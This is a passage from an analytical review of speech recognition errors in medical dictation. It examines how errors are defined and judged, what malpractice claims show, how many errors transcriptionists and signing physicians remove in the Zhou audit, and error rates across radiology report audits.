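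Some clinicians end their notes with disclaimers that assume readers can spot errors from context. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, quotes one that warns of wrong words and asks readers to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". Readers can't do this when "as needed" is missing after a dose of oxycodone.

Zhou's definition is the broadest in another respect, because it includes effects on billing and litigation. In one of the software's drafts, 10 October 2016 became 10 October 2000. A wrong date might lead an insurer to reject a bill without affecting the patient's treatment. Zhou and colleagues would then count the error as significant, but the emergency department team would not.

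These differences make the figures hard to compare. Significant errors appeared in 1.9% of reports at the Mayo Clinic and in 9.6% of Tygerberg's speech recognition reports in 2010. The software, the radiologists or the types of scan may explain some of that gap, but some of it must come from the definitions. Du Toit and colleagues counted any error that might affect management, while the Mayo transcriptionists excluded any error whose meaning they could work out.

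Later authors do not always distinguish errors of any kind from significant ones. Du Toit and colleagues cite a radiology audit by Quint and colleagues as finding errors of any kind in 22% of reports, while Lybarger and colleagues cite the same figure from that audit as the share with "potentially significant errors".

### Who decides, and how far they agree

The people applying these definitions had different backgrounds. At the Mayo Clinic, the judges were transcriptionists with between one and 23 years of experience, who were well placed to notice odd wording but not to judge how a surgeon would act on it. At Tygerberg, three senior radiologists decided by consensus whether each error was significant. They had to consider whether the text might be unclear to clinicians, but radiologists know the vocabulary of reports better than most of the doctors who receive them. A general practitioner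 might not realise that "speculation" should be "spiculation", which a radiologist sees at once.

Du Toit and colleagues say that there are no clear guidelines on what makes an error clinically significant, and that other radiologists might have decided differently. The three reviewers settled each case together, so the study doesn't measure how often they disagreed at first.

In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, two practising physicians classified the errors independently and then resolved their differences by discussion. Their initial agreement was 85.7%, which the paper defines as the "percentage overlap" between their classifications. This could be a percentage of all errors or only of those that at least one physician thought significant. If it covers only the errors that at least one physician thought significant, it shows strong agreement. If it covers all errors, it is no better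 than the physicians could have achieved by labelling at random, because fewer than one error in ten was significant at any stage of the audit. For example, if each physician had labelled 7% of the errors significant at random, both would have said "significant" for 0.5% of errors and "not significant" for 86.5%, for a total agreement of 87%. The paper does not report a statistic that corrects for chance.

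The signed notes had only 21 clinically significant errors, so a stricter or more lenient pair of physicians could have changed that count by a large fraction. The overall count of 328 errors does not depend on their opinion.

### From possible harm to actual harm

All four definitions concern what an error could do, and none of the audits set out to track what happened to patients afterward. When Knudson asked several medical records specialists about the emergency department findings, one wanted to know whether the errors had compromised care or billing, and another asked whether the apparent lack of harm was just luck.

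Zhou and colleagues followed up one small group of notes, which physicians had signed without filling in a blank left by the transcriptionist. They searched the patients' records and found no evidence that the omissions had carried over into later documents. This is mildly reassuring about those notes, but a blank is the error that later readers are least likely to copy without noticing.

Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, searched malpractice claims for speech recognition errors. According to Relias Media, they found nine cases of patient harm involving wrongly transcribed dictation among 51,000 closed claims, or about one in 5,700. Relias Media describes the claims as "from 2014", which could mean that year alone or the period since. The researchers also found that the number of cases had grown over time, which suggests a longer period.

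Nine claims is a small number even compared with other claims involving computers. *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* (2019) identified 248 cases involving health information technology among claims coded in the insurer CRICO's database in 2012 and 2013, under 1% of the total. The Doctors Company's *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* counts 216 claims closed between 2010 and 2018 in which electronic records contributed to an injury, or 1.1% of that insurer's claims. The company says the records were usually a contributing factor and not the main cause.

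Li Zhou, who worked on the claims study, told Relias Media that speech recognition had contributed to the nine cases but had not directly caused the harm. Other claims involved careless record-keeping, and Maxim Topaz, the lead author, said the team could not be certain how far the recognition errors were related to it. A wrong word remains in a signed note when the software misrecognizes speech and the clinician does not correct it. A claims file may record the wrong word without showing how much each failure contributed.

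Claims are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs. A case is counted only if a patient is injured, someone makes a claim, and an investigator connects the injury to a dictated word. That connection is hardest to make when the error is fluent, because it looks like something the doctor chose to write. If the hospital has not kept the recording, as in the Seattle study, there may be no way to prove otherwise. The nine cases show that recognition errors can contribute to injury, but they cannot give a rate of injury per document, because the number of dictated documents behind the 51,000 claims can't be determined from the claims total.

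In the best-known case, an Alabama patient died after receiving 80 units of insulin instead of eight, and even after a trial it is uncertain who or what made the error. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* blames the subcontractors' employees in India, who "incorrectly transcribed" the dose. Associated Press' *Ala. hospital must pay $140M in ex-patient's death* (2012) says that the dictation was "computerized" and relayed to India, and that the orders were then copied wrongly. Journal of AHIMA's *Shortcomings in Speech-Recognition Technology* says that the doctor dictated "eight units", the software wrote "80 units", and neither the transcriptionist nor the quality reviewers caught it. The Joint Commission calls the case "related to" speech recognition. People and software can both confuse "eight" with "eighty", so the error alone does not identify its source, but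 the software's original draft, if there was one, could.

*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* also describes a second verdict, for $11.2 million. A hospital patient with a history of seizures was receiving 150 mg of the anti-seizure drug Keppra instead of 1,500 mg, and had a seizure that caused permanent neurological damage. The review attributes this to a "similar error" in transcription, but again doesn't specify whether a person or a program made it.

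The insulin case is weak evidence about errors that remain after sign-off, because the physician had neither reviewed nor signed the discharge summary. The signed documents were still being scanned into the hospital's system, so a nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an admission order that bore the physician's signature. The rehabilitation facility received an order that looked valid, but the physician had never checked the dose.

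## How many errors transcriptionists and signing physicians each remove

The physician in the Alabama case had not reviewed the discharge summary, so it is unknown whether a review would have caught the wrong dose. In their 2018 audit of back-end dictation, Zhou and colleagues measured how much review catches by counting the errors in documents before and after two successive reviews, the transcriptionist's edit and the physician's check before signing.

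In 2016, 144 physicians aged 28 to 80 dictated the 217 notes. According to Zhou's final report, 167 of the notes were from Partners HealthCare in Boston and 50 from University of Colorado Health. The team drew the notes at random within each document type, taking 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operative notes. They compared the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed version of each note with a reference transcript of the recording.

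### From 8,161 errors to 328

| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with an error | 209 (96.3%) | 126 (58.1%) | 92 (42.4%) |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |

(The paper prints 129 as the number of notes with an error after transcription, but its own percentage and its figures for the three types of note both give 126.)

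The share of errors that each reviewer removed follows from these counts:

net removal = (errors before the review − errors after it) ÷ errors before it

Transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors, reducing them from 8,161 to 461. Signing physicians removed 29% of the remaining 461, leaving 328. Transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and physicians removed 49% of those that reached them.

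The signed notes contained 328 errors, equal to 4.0% of the 8,161 in the software's drafts. For clinically significant errors, the counts were 21 and 468, or 4.5%. The two reviews together were therefore no better at removing significant errors than at removing errors in general. Physicians removed a larger share of the significant errors than of the others, of which they removed only 27%. But transcriptionists had removed a slightly smaller share of significant errors than of others, which cancelled out the benefit.

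Transcriptionists removed 7,700 of the 7,833 errors that disappeared between the draft and the signature, and physicians removed the other 133. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools for dentistry (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), attributes the fall in notes with a significant error, from 63.6% to 7.8%, to "human review" in a passage on editing and approval by clinicians. But most of that fall came during transcription, when the number of such notes dropped by 106, compared with 15 during the physicians' review.

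Transcriptionists and physicians did different jobs, so the percentages do not show that physicians are worse proofreaders. A transcriptionist had the recording and a draft with an average of 38 errors, many of them glaring. The physician usually had only the text, with an average of two errors left, which a trained listener had either missed or made. Anyone would remove a smaller share of such errors, and the 29% measures what a second check added after a good first one.

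### Why these are net figures

A reviewer who corrects ten errors and makes three new ones removes a net seven. *A National Web Conference on Improving Health IT Safety* (Payne and Zhou, 2017) presented early results from 169 of the notes. In one, a physician had dictated the painkiller celecoxib, but the software did not capture the name and the transcriptionist left a blank. The signed note listed naproxen, a different painkiller. If the blank and the wrong drug each counted as one error, the physician removed a net zero, even though an obvious gap had become a false statement that reads normally.

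Physicians also deleted information from 37 of the 217 notes before signing, which removed any errors in it, whether or not they had noticed them. They added information to 59 notes, and the annotators had no recording to check it against, so they probably did not count mistakes in it as errors. The share of errors that physicians noticed and corrected could therefore be higher or lower than 29%.

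Signing physicians can change a document far more than this. In the Seattle study of progress notes by Lybarger and colleagues, physicians added 40% of the words in the final notes while editing, mostly in long new passages. The researchers had no recordings, so they could not calculate the net number of errors removed.

Two other problems may have made the transcriptionists' 94% somewhat too high. The students who wrote the reference transcripts used the transcriptionist's version as a guide. If a student accepted a word that the transcriptionist had misheard, the mistake became part of the standard and nobody counted it. Errors that remain after editing are also harder to spot than those in a raw draft, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the annotators may have missed a larger share of them. The 33 notes used to test agreement between annotators included no signed versions.

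However, the audit doesn't measure how often transcriptionists catch a physician's own mistakes, because a transcript that repeats such a mistake still matches the recording. In *Error rates in physician dictation*, 79 transcriptionists noted the mistakes they heard in 2,391 dictations during one working day and found roughly 32 per 100 dictations.

### Two counts for the same office notes

The figure of 29% also depends on which of two published numbers is right. For office notes after transcription, the 2018 paper lists 239 errors in its table of error rates but 128 in its table of error types. Using 239 instead of 128 would raise the total after transcription from 461 to 572, and the physicians' net removal would be (572 − 328) ÷ 572, or 43%. The transcriptionists' share would fall only from 94% to 93%.

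The correct count for office notes is probably 128. Added to the 195 errors in discharge summaries and 138 in operative notes, it gives the paper's total of 461. It also fits the average of 0.3 errors per 100 words that the paper gives elsewhere for office notes at this stage.

The early results also support a final total of 128 errors rather than 239. Payne and Zhou reported 96 errors after transcription in the first 55 office notes, or 1.7 per note. A total of 128 would leave 32 errors in the remaining 28 notes, or 1.1 each, while 239 would leave 143, or 5.1 each, three times the earlier rate. The figure of 239 is probably a misprint, so the calculations here use 128.

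The early results also show how much the count of significant errors depended on judgement. In February 2017, the team reported that 40% of the 169 drafts, or about 68, contained a clinically significant error. The published figure is 138 of 217 drafts. Even if all 48 added drafts had contained a significant error, the total would have been only about 116, so the team must have reclassified some errors in the original notes as significant. The 49% is also imprecise because only 41 significant errors reached the physicians. Treating each error as an independent trial gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 64%.

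### The errors physicians left

Transcriptionists removed a similar share of nearly every type of error, but the share physicians removed varied by type. The table uses the general error types described earlier and combines the less common substitutions.

| Type of error | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed | Transcriptionists' net removal | Physicians' net removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
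| Deletion | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Insertion | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 96% | 18% |
| Enunciation | 1,489 | 99 | 58 | 93% | 41% |
| Nonsense | 574 | 31 | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| Punctuation | 436 | 5 | 5 | 99% | 0% |
| Number | 214 | 12 | 10 | 94% | 17% |
| Other substitutions | 419 | 41 | 29 | 90% | 29% |

Physicians removed 46% of the enunciation and nonsense errors, in which the software had written the wrong words, but only 22% of the deletions and insertions. One would expect this difference if physicians relied on the text. Deletions are especially hard to see there, but a transcriptionist who plays the recording can hear the missing word.

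Some of the errors that both reviewers missed fit this explanation. In one note, the software left out menorrhagia (heavy menstrual bleeding) and a gluten allergy, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored them. But both reviewers also missed wrong words. After both reviews, a note about a patient's menstruation still said that she "continues to have daily standing", which makes little sense. The physician had said "staining".

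Physicians did best at correcting drug names and doses, reducing medication errors from 15 after transcription to six in the signed notes. Errors in physical examinations, laboratory tests and imaging totaled 21 both before and after the physicians' review. These numbers are small, and 14 of the 15 physical examination errors were in discharge summaries, so a few poorly checked notes could account for much of the pattern.

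The share of errors that involved clinical information rose from 15.8% in the drafts to 26.9% after transcription, because transcriptionists removed 95% of the errors in ordinary English but 90% of those in clinical information. The share was about the same in the signed notes, at 25.9%. Except for medications, physicians were not much better at catching errors in clinical content than in ordinary English.

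### Clean notes and neglected ones

The errors left after signing were more clustered than chance would predict. All of them were in 92 of the 217 signed notes, which averaged 3.6 errors each.

Physicians' review reduced the number of notes with errors from 126 to 92, but the average number of errors in each affected note hardly changed, going from 3.7 to 3.6. Some physicians may have read their notes closely and removed every error, while others changed almost nothing. The published totals do not track individual notes, however, and the same averages could arise if physicians cleared the notes with one or two errors and removed a few errors from the worst notes.

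Blanks left in signed notes are more direct evidence that some physicians hardly read what they signed. Sixteen signed notes, or 7.4% of the sample, still contained a transcriptionist's blank, flanked by question marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a checklist from the transcriptionists' professional association, lists distorted audio and clipped or omitted dictation among the causes of blanks. A transcriptionist therefore often can't fill in a blank, and the physician is the person most likely to know the missing word.

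Zhou and colleagues do not say how many blanks the physicians received, so it is hard to judge how often physicians filled them in. In *A National Web Conference on Improving Health IT Safety* (2017), AHRQ's record of questions and answers from the event where the team presented its early results, Zhou recalls only that "We saw a lot of question marks." The error counts give a rough minimum for the share left unfilled. Blanks belong to a miscellaneous class of clinical errors, which numbered 35 after transcription. If the annotators put every blank in that class, physicians left at least 16 of at most 35 unfilled, or at least 46%, even though blanks were the easiest errors in the audit to see.

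A physician may open a note and still leave a blank unfilled, either because they can't remember the word days later or because they think the sentence is clear enough without it. Zhou and colleagues, however, take the blanks as a sign that some clinicians review their notes superficially or not at all.

The audit's "physician review time" measures how long a note waited for a signature, not how long anyone spent reading it, so it cannot settle the matter. The average wait was four and a half days, and the shortest was recorded as zero minutes. The physician who signed that note may not have read it, but the recorded time would be about the same if the physician had read a short note for 20 seconds. The paper also does not compare errors in notes signed quickly with those in notes signed late.

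### Office notes, operative notes and discharge summaries

The average of 29% conceals a large difference between office notes and the other two types.

| Type of note | Errors in draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed | Physicians' net removal | Survival fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 | 59% | 2.1% |
| Operative notes | 1,756 | 138 | 112 | 19% | 6.4% |
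| Discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 | 16% | 4.2% |

More than half of the 133 errors that physicians removed were in office notes. When they reviewed hospital documents, they removed fewer than one error in five. Operative notes had the lowest error rate in draft, at 5.6 per 100 words compared with 9.1 for discharge summaries, but the largest share of their errors remained. Signed operative notes and discharge summaries each had about 0.4 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.1 for office notes.

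Office notes still had the largest share of significant errors after signing, with nine of the 21, while the other two types had six each. Physicians removed about half of the significant errors in all three types. The extra errors they removed from office notes were therefore mostly minor, and a low overall error rate did not mean the significant errors were gone.

Error rates differed between specialties in the drafts, but not significantly in the signed notes. Surgeons' drafts had 6.0 errors per 100 words, compared with 8.1 for other physicians. Drafts by general practitioners, internists and family doctors had 8.7, compared with 6.9 for everyone else. After signing, every group had between 0.3 and 0.4. Male and female physicians had similar rates at every stage. Older physicians' drafts had slightly fewer errors, but age accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

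### Two institutions with the same software

Both health systems, which the paper calls A and B, used the same dictation product, Nuance's eScription. Drafts had 7.6 errors per 100 words at A and 6.6 at B, a difference small enough to be chance. After transcriptionists edited the drafts, the rates were 0.3 at A and 0.7 at B. In the signed notes, they were 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B, a threefold difference.

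Nearly all of this difference arose during transcription. A's transcriptionists removed about 96% of the errors in the drafts, and B's removed about 89%. The physicians at each institution then removed about 0.1 errors per 100 words. On these rounded figures, B's physicians received notes with more than twice the error rate of A's but did not remove noticeably more errors.

The mix of documents may explain part of the difference. All 83 office notes came from Boston, and office notes had the lowest error rate after signing. If each type of note had the same error rate at both institutions, signed notes would average about 0.25 errors per 100 words in Boston and 0.4 in Colorado. The mix would therefore account for less than half of the gap if A was Boston. If A was Colorado, the mix would have hidden part of the true difference between the institutions. Comparing them on the same type of note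 would have settled the question, but the paper does not do this.

### Physicians correcting the software alone

Every note in the audit had passed through a transcriptionist, so there was no front-end group to show how many errors physicians would remove from an unedited draft. If they removed only 29% of the 8,161 errors, about 5,800 would remain, or more than five per 100 words. They would probably remove more than that, because raw drafts contain many obvious errors that transcriptionists had removed before these physicians saw the text, and a physician who knows that nobody else has checked a draft may read it more carefully. Payne and Zhou also point out that front-end software might make fewer errors because it can adapt to one physician's voice.

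A small experiment in the same project suggests how many errors physicians remove without transcriptionists. Ten Boston physicians dictated notes about fictional patients with front-end software while researchers filmed them. The software made 63 errors, and the physicians corrected 37 (59%). They corrected all eight errors that involved medical terms and left 26 that did not.

The physicians in the experiment missed about two in five of the software's errors, even though the conditions favoured careful correction. They knew that researchers were recording them, and they could see the words on the screen as they dictated. In the audit, half of the notes waited most of a day or longer for a signature, so the physicians may have remembered less of what they had said by the time they signed.

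## Error rates in signed radiology reports

Radiologists began correcting their own speech recognition drafts earlier than most other physicians, and radiology departments have audited the results many times. In these audits, the share of signed reports with at least one error ranged from about 5% to 68%. Nearly all the auditors read the text without the recording, so these figures are probably too low.

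### The main audits

Several audits compared radiology reports dictated using speech recognition with reports typed by transcriptionists. The oldest data come from Aberdeen Royal Infirmary in Scotland, where clinicians had complained of more errors since the hospital introduced speech recognition. McGurk and colleagues (2008) had one radiologist read 1,887 reports from a week in May 2002, and three radiologists then judged how serious the errors were. According to *Speech recognition boosts error rates in radiology reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 56 of 1,160 speech recognition reports (4.8%) contained errors, compared with 15 of 727 typed reports (2.1%). None of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment, but 37 reports contained an error that made the meaning unclear, such as "the liver is empty-handed dense".

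Later comparisons found higher error rates. Basma and colleagues (2011) read 615 breast imaging reports by Toronto radiologists from January 2009 to April 2010. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, 70 of the 308 speech recognition reports (23%) contained a major error, compared with 12 of the 307 transcribed reports (4%). At Tygerberg, du Toit and colleagues checked the first 300 reports of each kind from March 2010 and found errors in 77 speech recognition reports (25.6%) and 28 transcribed reports (9.3%). Clinically significant errors appeared in 29 of the speech recognition reports and seven of the transcribed ones. Four years later, 73 of another 300 speech recognition reports (24.3%) contained an error.

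Du Toit and colleagues also cite a 2008 audit by Pezzullo and colleagues, in which 35% of reports produced with speech recognition still contained errors after sign-off. Before sign-off, 90% of them had contained errors, compared with 10% of transcribed reports.

Other audits examined only speech-recognised reports. Quint and colleagues (2008) checked 256 CT reports at the University of Michigan, mostly on patients with known or suspected lung or oesophageal cancer whose cases doctors discussed at weekly conferences. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, 59 reports contained 96 errors in total that could confuse or misinform a reader. The published rate is 22%, although 59 out of 256 is 23%. *Non-Clinical Errors Using Voice Recognition Dictation Software for Radiology Reports* (Chang, Strahan and Jolley, 2011) reported errors in 11% of 379 X-ray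 reports and 36% of 631 other reports from Melbourne. In the largest audit, at the Mayo Clinic, Ringler and colleagues found errors in 9.7% of 213,977 reports and material errors in 1.9%.

Three audits presented at conferences widen the range of reported error rates. At Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia, Ronald Dolin's team found errors in 146 of 395 reports from early 2006, or 37%, according to AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate*. Zombor Zoltani and colleagues at the University of Maryland read nearly 18,000 reports and found that 31.6% were free of errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Factors affecting error rate in speech recognition dictation*. At Cork University Hospital in Ireland, Maria Twomey and colleagues found errors in 12% of 350 CT reports on cancer patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital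 to improve speech recognition*.

| Audit | Signed reports | What counted as an error | Recognised reports with an error | Transcribed reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGurk, Aberdeen | 1,887 of various types, 2002 | Errors of content | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Pezzullo, private practice | Published 2008 | Any error | 35% | 10% (before sign-off) |
| Quint, Michigan | 256 CT, 2006–2008 | Errors that could confuse or misinform | 22% | – |
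| Chang, Melbourne | 379 X-ray and 631 other, 2008 | Any, including punctuation | X-ray 11%, other 36% | – |
| Basma, Toronto | 615 breast imaging, 2009–2010 | Major errors | 23% | 4% |
| du Toit, Tygerberg | 600 of various types, 2010 | Any text error | 25.6% | 9.3% |
| du Toit, Tygerberg | 300 of various types, 2014 | Any text error | 24.3% | – |
| Ringler, Mayo Clinic | 213,977 of various types, 2011–2014 | Any except punctuation | 9.7% | – |
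| Dolin, Thomas Jefferson (conference) | 395, 2006 | Any error | 37% | – |
| Twomey, Cork (conference) | 350 CT, 2008–2011 | Any error | 12% | – |
| Zoltani, Maryland (conference) | Nearly 18,000 | Any, including formatting and punctuation | 68% | – |

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2016 guidelines set a target of errors in fewer than 5% of reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *UKRC* (2017). Among the table's error rates for speech-recognised reports, only Aberdeen's meets this target.

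### Why the results run from 5% to 68%

The Maryland and Mayo audits each reviewed a random 5% of a large academic department's reports over about three years, but the Maryland error rate is seven times as high. Much of the difference probably arises because the Maryland team counted formatting and punctuation errors, while the Mayo transcriptionists ignored punctuation.

The gap remains when only more serious errors are compared. The Maryland team found potentially confusing errors in 2,709 reports, about 15% of the total, while the Mayo transcriptionists found material errors in 1.9%. But misspellings were the largest group of potentially confusing errors at Maryland, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA*, a report from the conference. At Mayo, a misspelling counted as immaterial if the transcriptionist could work out the meaning. The Toronto team's "major" errors, which were supposed to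 affect a reader's understanding, were also a broad class. The 85 in speech recognition reports included 11 errors in punctuation, four in verb tense and three in plurals.

Two audits found similar rates of reports with unclear meaning. At Aberdeen, 37 reports were unclear, or 2.0% of all recognised and transcribed reports combined, and at Mayo, material errors affected 1.9% of reports. The departments used different software about a decade apart, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that garbled passages are much rarer in signed reports than the headline error rates imply.

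The Thomas Jefferson audit of 395 reports found 239 errors, of which 40 (17%) were significant. At most 40 reports (10%) could therefore have contained a significant error, but AuntMinnie reported that speech recognition had introduced significant errors into almost one in five signed reports. Nearly half of all the errors were missing or extra words that didn't change the meaning. Dolin set the criteria for significance and applied them himself, and some audience members objected that the criteria left out too much.

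The type of examination also has a large effect, probably in part because CT and MRI reports are longer than X-ray reports. If errors occurred at random at the same rate per word, a report would have to be about 3.8 times as long for its chance of containing an error to rise from 11% to 36%, the difference that Chang's team found in Melbourne. A CT report could plausibly be that much longer than a short X-ray report, so the software need not have performed any worse on the complex examinations.

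An audit's overall error rate depends on which reports the auditors choose. AuntMinnie's *Audit of radiology report errors stimulates change* says that X-rays made up 75% of the 52,573 reports from which the Melbourne team drew its sample, but only 38% of the sample itself. Combining the two published rates gives about 27% for the sample, but weighting them by the department's actual mix of work gives about 17%. The Michigan and Cork teams read only CT reports, so their figures are a poor guide to error rates in the X-ray reports that take up much of a radiologist's day.

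Breast imaging shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In Toronto, 35% of breast MRI reports dictated with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 15% of mammography reports. Reports on interventional procedures such as biopsies had the lowest rate, at 13%. But at Mayo, the odds of an error were 1.91 times as high in reports on procedures as in diagnostic reports. The Mayo figure covers procedures in many specialties, and these may take longer to describe than a breast biopsy. The odds at Mayo were also 1.55 times as high when a radiologist reinterpreted an examination from another hospital.

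Individual radiologists differ too, but small audits are poor evidence of this. An audit presented at a conference by NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen area, found that five consultants had error rates between 6% and 16% in reports from late 2012. AuntMinnieEurope's *Long reports prone to speech recognition errors* gives the sample as 50 reports "from five consultants and one registrar", but the percentages make sense only if each doctor supplied 50. With 50 reports each, five consultants with the same true error rate of 11% would typically show a spread of about ten percentage points by chance alone, which is the spread the audit found.

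The Mayo audit averaged about 1,450 reports per radiologist, enough to establish that error rates really varied among them. AuntMinnie also reported a wide range among the 19 radiologists in Melbourne. Still, errors were widespread at Thomas Jefferson, where 40 of the 41 radiologists had at least one in a sample of only five to ten reports each.

The reason for an audit may also affect its result. The Aberdeen, Melbourne and Cork departments all investigated after someone noticed mistakes in reports. Departments with no obvious problem have less reason to audit and probably publish less often. The Mayo figures are less vulnerable to this bias because they came from routine quality control, and Mayo's error rate is among the lowest in the table.

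### What radiologists believed about their own reports

While Quint's team was checking reports in Michigan, it asked all 106 faculty radiologists to estimate what percentage of the department's final reports contained errors that could cause confusion or misinterpretation. Of the 88 who replied, 35 chose 5% or less, 20 chose 5% to 10%, and 20 chose 10% to 20%. Only eight chose 20% to 30%, the range that contained the audit's result. Respondents were more optimistic about their own reports, with 56% putting their personal rate below 5%.

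Quint concluded that radiologists were unaware of the errors and that this probably contributed to the high rate. But the survey asked about all the department's reports, while the audit covered CT reports on cancer patients, which are unusually long and complex. Quint's team acknowledged that shorter reports might have had a different error rate.

The Melbourne figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. There, X-ray reports made up three-quarters of the work and contained errors about 0.31 times as often as other reports. If the same had been true in Michigan, the rate for the whole department would have been

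22% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.31) ≈ 11%

On that assumption, the radiologists who chose 10% to 20% were right and those who chose 5% to 10% were close. The 35 who chose 5% or less would still have guessed at most half the actual rate. The calculation uses another hospital's mix of work and a ratio that covers errors of every kind, so it shows only that the survey may exaggerate how wrong the radiologists were.

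After hearing about the results, a Michigan radiologist reviewed 100 randomly selected reports and found that his own rate of significant errors was 25%. That is close to the audit's figure, but it describes one person and would depend on how many of the 100 were CT reports.

### Second-language speakers

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether radiologists who speak English as a second language leave more errors. The Michigan and Toronto teams found no significant difference. Anabel Scaranelo, one of the Toronto researchers, told Diagnostic Imaging (*Speech recognition brings breast imaging report errors*) that they had expected a higher rate among non-native speakers, "but that didn't happen".

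At Tygerberg, 27.6% of speech recognition reports by second-language English speakers contained an error, compared with 19.5% of those by radiologists whose home language was English. Du Toit and colleagues conclude that second-language speakers are at greater risk of errors, but they give no significance test for this comparison. The department had only 34 radiologists, and each could contribute many reports, so a few error-prone radiologists might account for the gap.

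At Aberdeen too, non-native speakers had errors in more of their recognised reports (5.9%) than native speakers did (4.2%). Du Toit and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but the published percentages imply roughly 430 reports by non-native speakers and 730 by native speakers. With those numbers, the gap of 1.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.3, so a simple test cannot rule out chance. The original analysis may have reached significance by allowing for other factors, such as where the radiologist was dictating. A quiet room reduced errors at Aberdeen, more for speech recognition than for transcription.

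In transcribed reports at Aberdeen, the order was reversed, with errors in 1.8% of reports by non-native speakers and 2.2% of those by native speakers. This fits better with the software having trouble with non-native speakers' speech than with their being worse at proofreading English, which should have led to more errors in their transcribed reports too. However, the transcribed reports contained too few errors to settle the point.

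The Maryland team also found more errors among second-language speakers, but Zoltani cautioned that the audit included few of them. Radiologists at Cork found that the software often misrecognized their Irish accents, and that it did better when they gave troublesome words an American pronunciation. First language may therefore matter less than how well the software handles a radiologist's accent. It can handle some second-language speakers' accents better than some native speakers', which could explain why different departments got different results.

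### Seniority and experience with the system

Seniority made little consistent difference to error rates. The Toronto, Tygerberg and Maryland teams found no effect. At Aberdeen, with both dictation methods combined, errors appeared in 2.7% of reports by junior registrars (doctors in their first three years of radiology training), 5.2% of those by senior registrars and 3.6% of those by consultants. In the Grampian audit, the only registrar had a lower error rate (4%) than any of the five consultants. Senior doctors may handle more complicated cases and write longer reports, which could hide any advantage they have in proofreading.

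A trainee's report often has a second reader, which complicates comparisons with reports by senior radiologists. In Michigan, 18% of reports signed by both a trainee and a faculty radiologist contained significant errors, compared with 24% of those signed by faculty alone. This fits the Basel study, in which seniors made many changes to residents' reports before signing them. At Cork, however, 60% of the errors were in reports that both a trainee and a consultant had read. Two people may have read more than 60% of all the reports, so this percentage does not show that a second reader increased errors. Twomey wrote that consultants probably introduced errors while changing the trainee's text and then signed without proofreading their changes.

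The evidence is also mixed on whether error rates fall as people get used to the system. At Tygerberg, the rate hardly changed between 2010, when the department had used speech recognition for six weeks, and 2014. The hospital had installed a larger server by then but had not changed the software. Du Toit and colleagues say this casts doubt on the idea that accuracy improves with use. The share of reports with clinically significant errors fell from 9.6% to 6%, but the difference could be due to chance.

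However, the department's staff had probably changed between 2010 and 2014. In 2010, 24 of the 34 radiologists were trainees, and those in their first two years of training produced 44.5% of the reports dictated with speech recognition. Many of them would have finished or moved on by 2014, leaving new trainees to learn the system. Individual radiologists could therefore have improved without the department's error rate falling.

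At Mayo, the error rate fell by 4.3% over 40 months. The paper does not specify whether this means 4.3 percentage points, a large drop from an average of 9.7%, or 4.3% of the starting rate, a very small one. A new dictation microphone made no significant difference. The radiologists were also under regular audit, so practice alone may not explain the fall.

Twomey told AuntMinnieEurope that Cork's error rate fell from 14% for reports written in 2008 to 3% for those from 2011, but according to the same article, the rate was consistent throughout the period. The consistent rate may be only for errors serious enough to affect treatment, which appeared in 3% of reports overall. If so, almost every error left in 2011 would have been serious, which seems unlikely, so the evidence of improvement at Cork is weak.

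Errors were not rare even in departments experienced with speech recognition. Thomas Jefferson had used its system for 16 months before the audit that found errors in 37% of reports, and the Melbourne department had used its own since 2004.

### Recognised reports compared with transcribed ones

In all three audits that compared signed reports of both kinds, recognised reports did worse. They contained errors 2.3 times as often as transcribed reports at Aberdeen, 2.8 times as often at Tygerberg and almost six times as often in Toronto. (AuntMinnieEurope's article says "eight times more likely", which is probably an odds ratio. Odds ratios exceed the simple ratio of percentages when errors are common, and Basma's team also adjusted for other factors.)

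None of these departments assigned reports to a method at random. At Tygerberg, radiologists chose which method to use. Some may have sent their longest reports to the typists, which would make transcription look worse than it was, while others may have used speech recognition for reports they wanted to finish quickly. In Toronto, only 11 of the 33 speakers used both methods, so the comparison is partly between different people.

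The Toronto results make it unlikely that the type of examination explains the difference, because the gap appeared in every type. Major errors affected 35% of MRI reports produced with speech recognition and 7% of those transcribed. The corresponding figures were 13% and 4% for interventional procedures, and 15% and 0% for mammography. Rana, Hurst and colleagues (2005), in *Voice recognition for radiology reporting*, avoided differences in examination type by entering reports on the same 220 examinations with both methods. Du Toit and colleagues list that study among those that found more errors with speech recognition.

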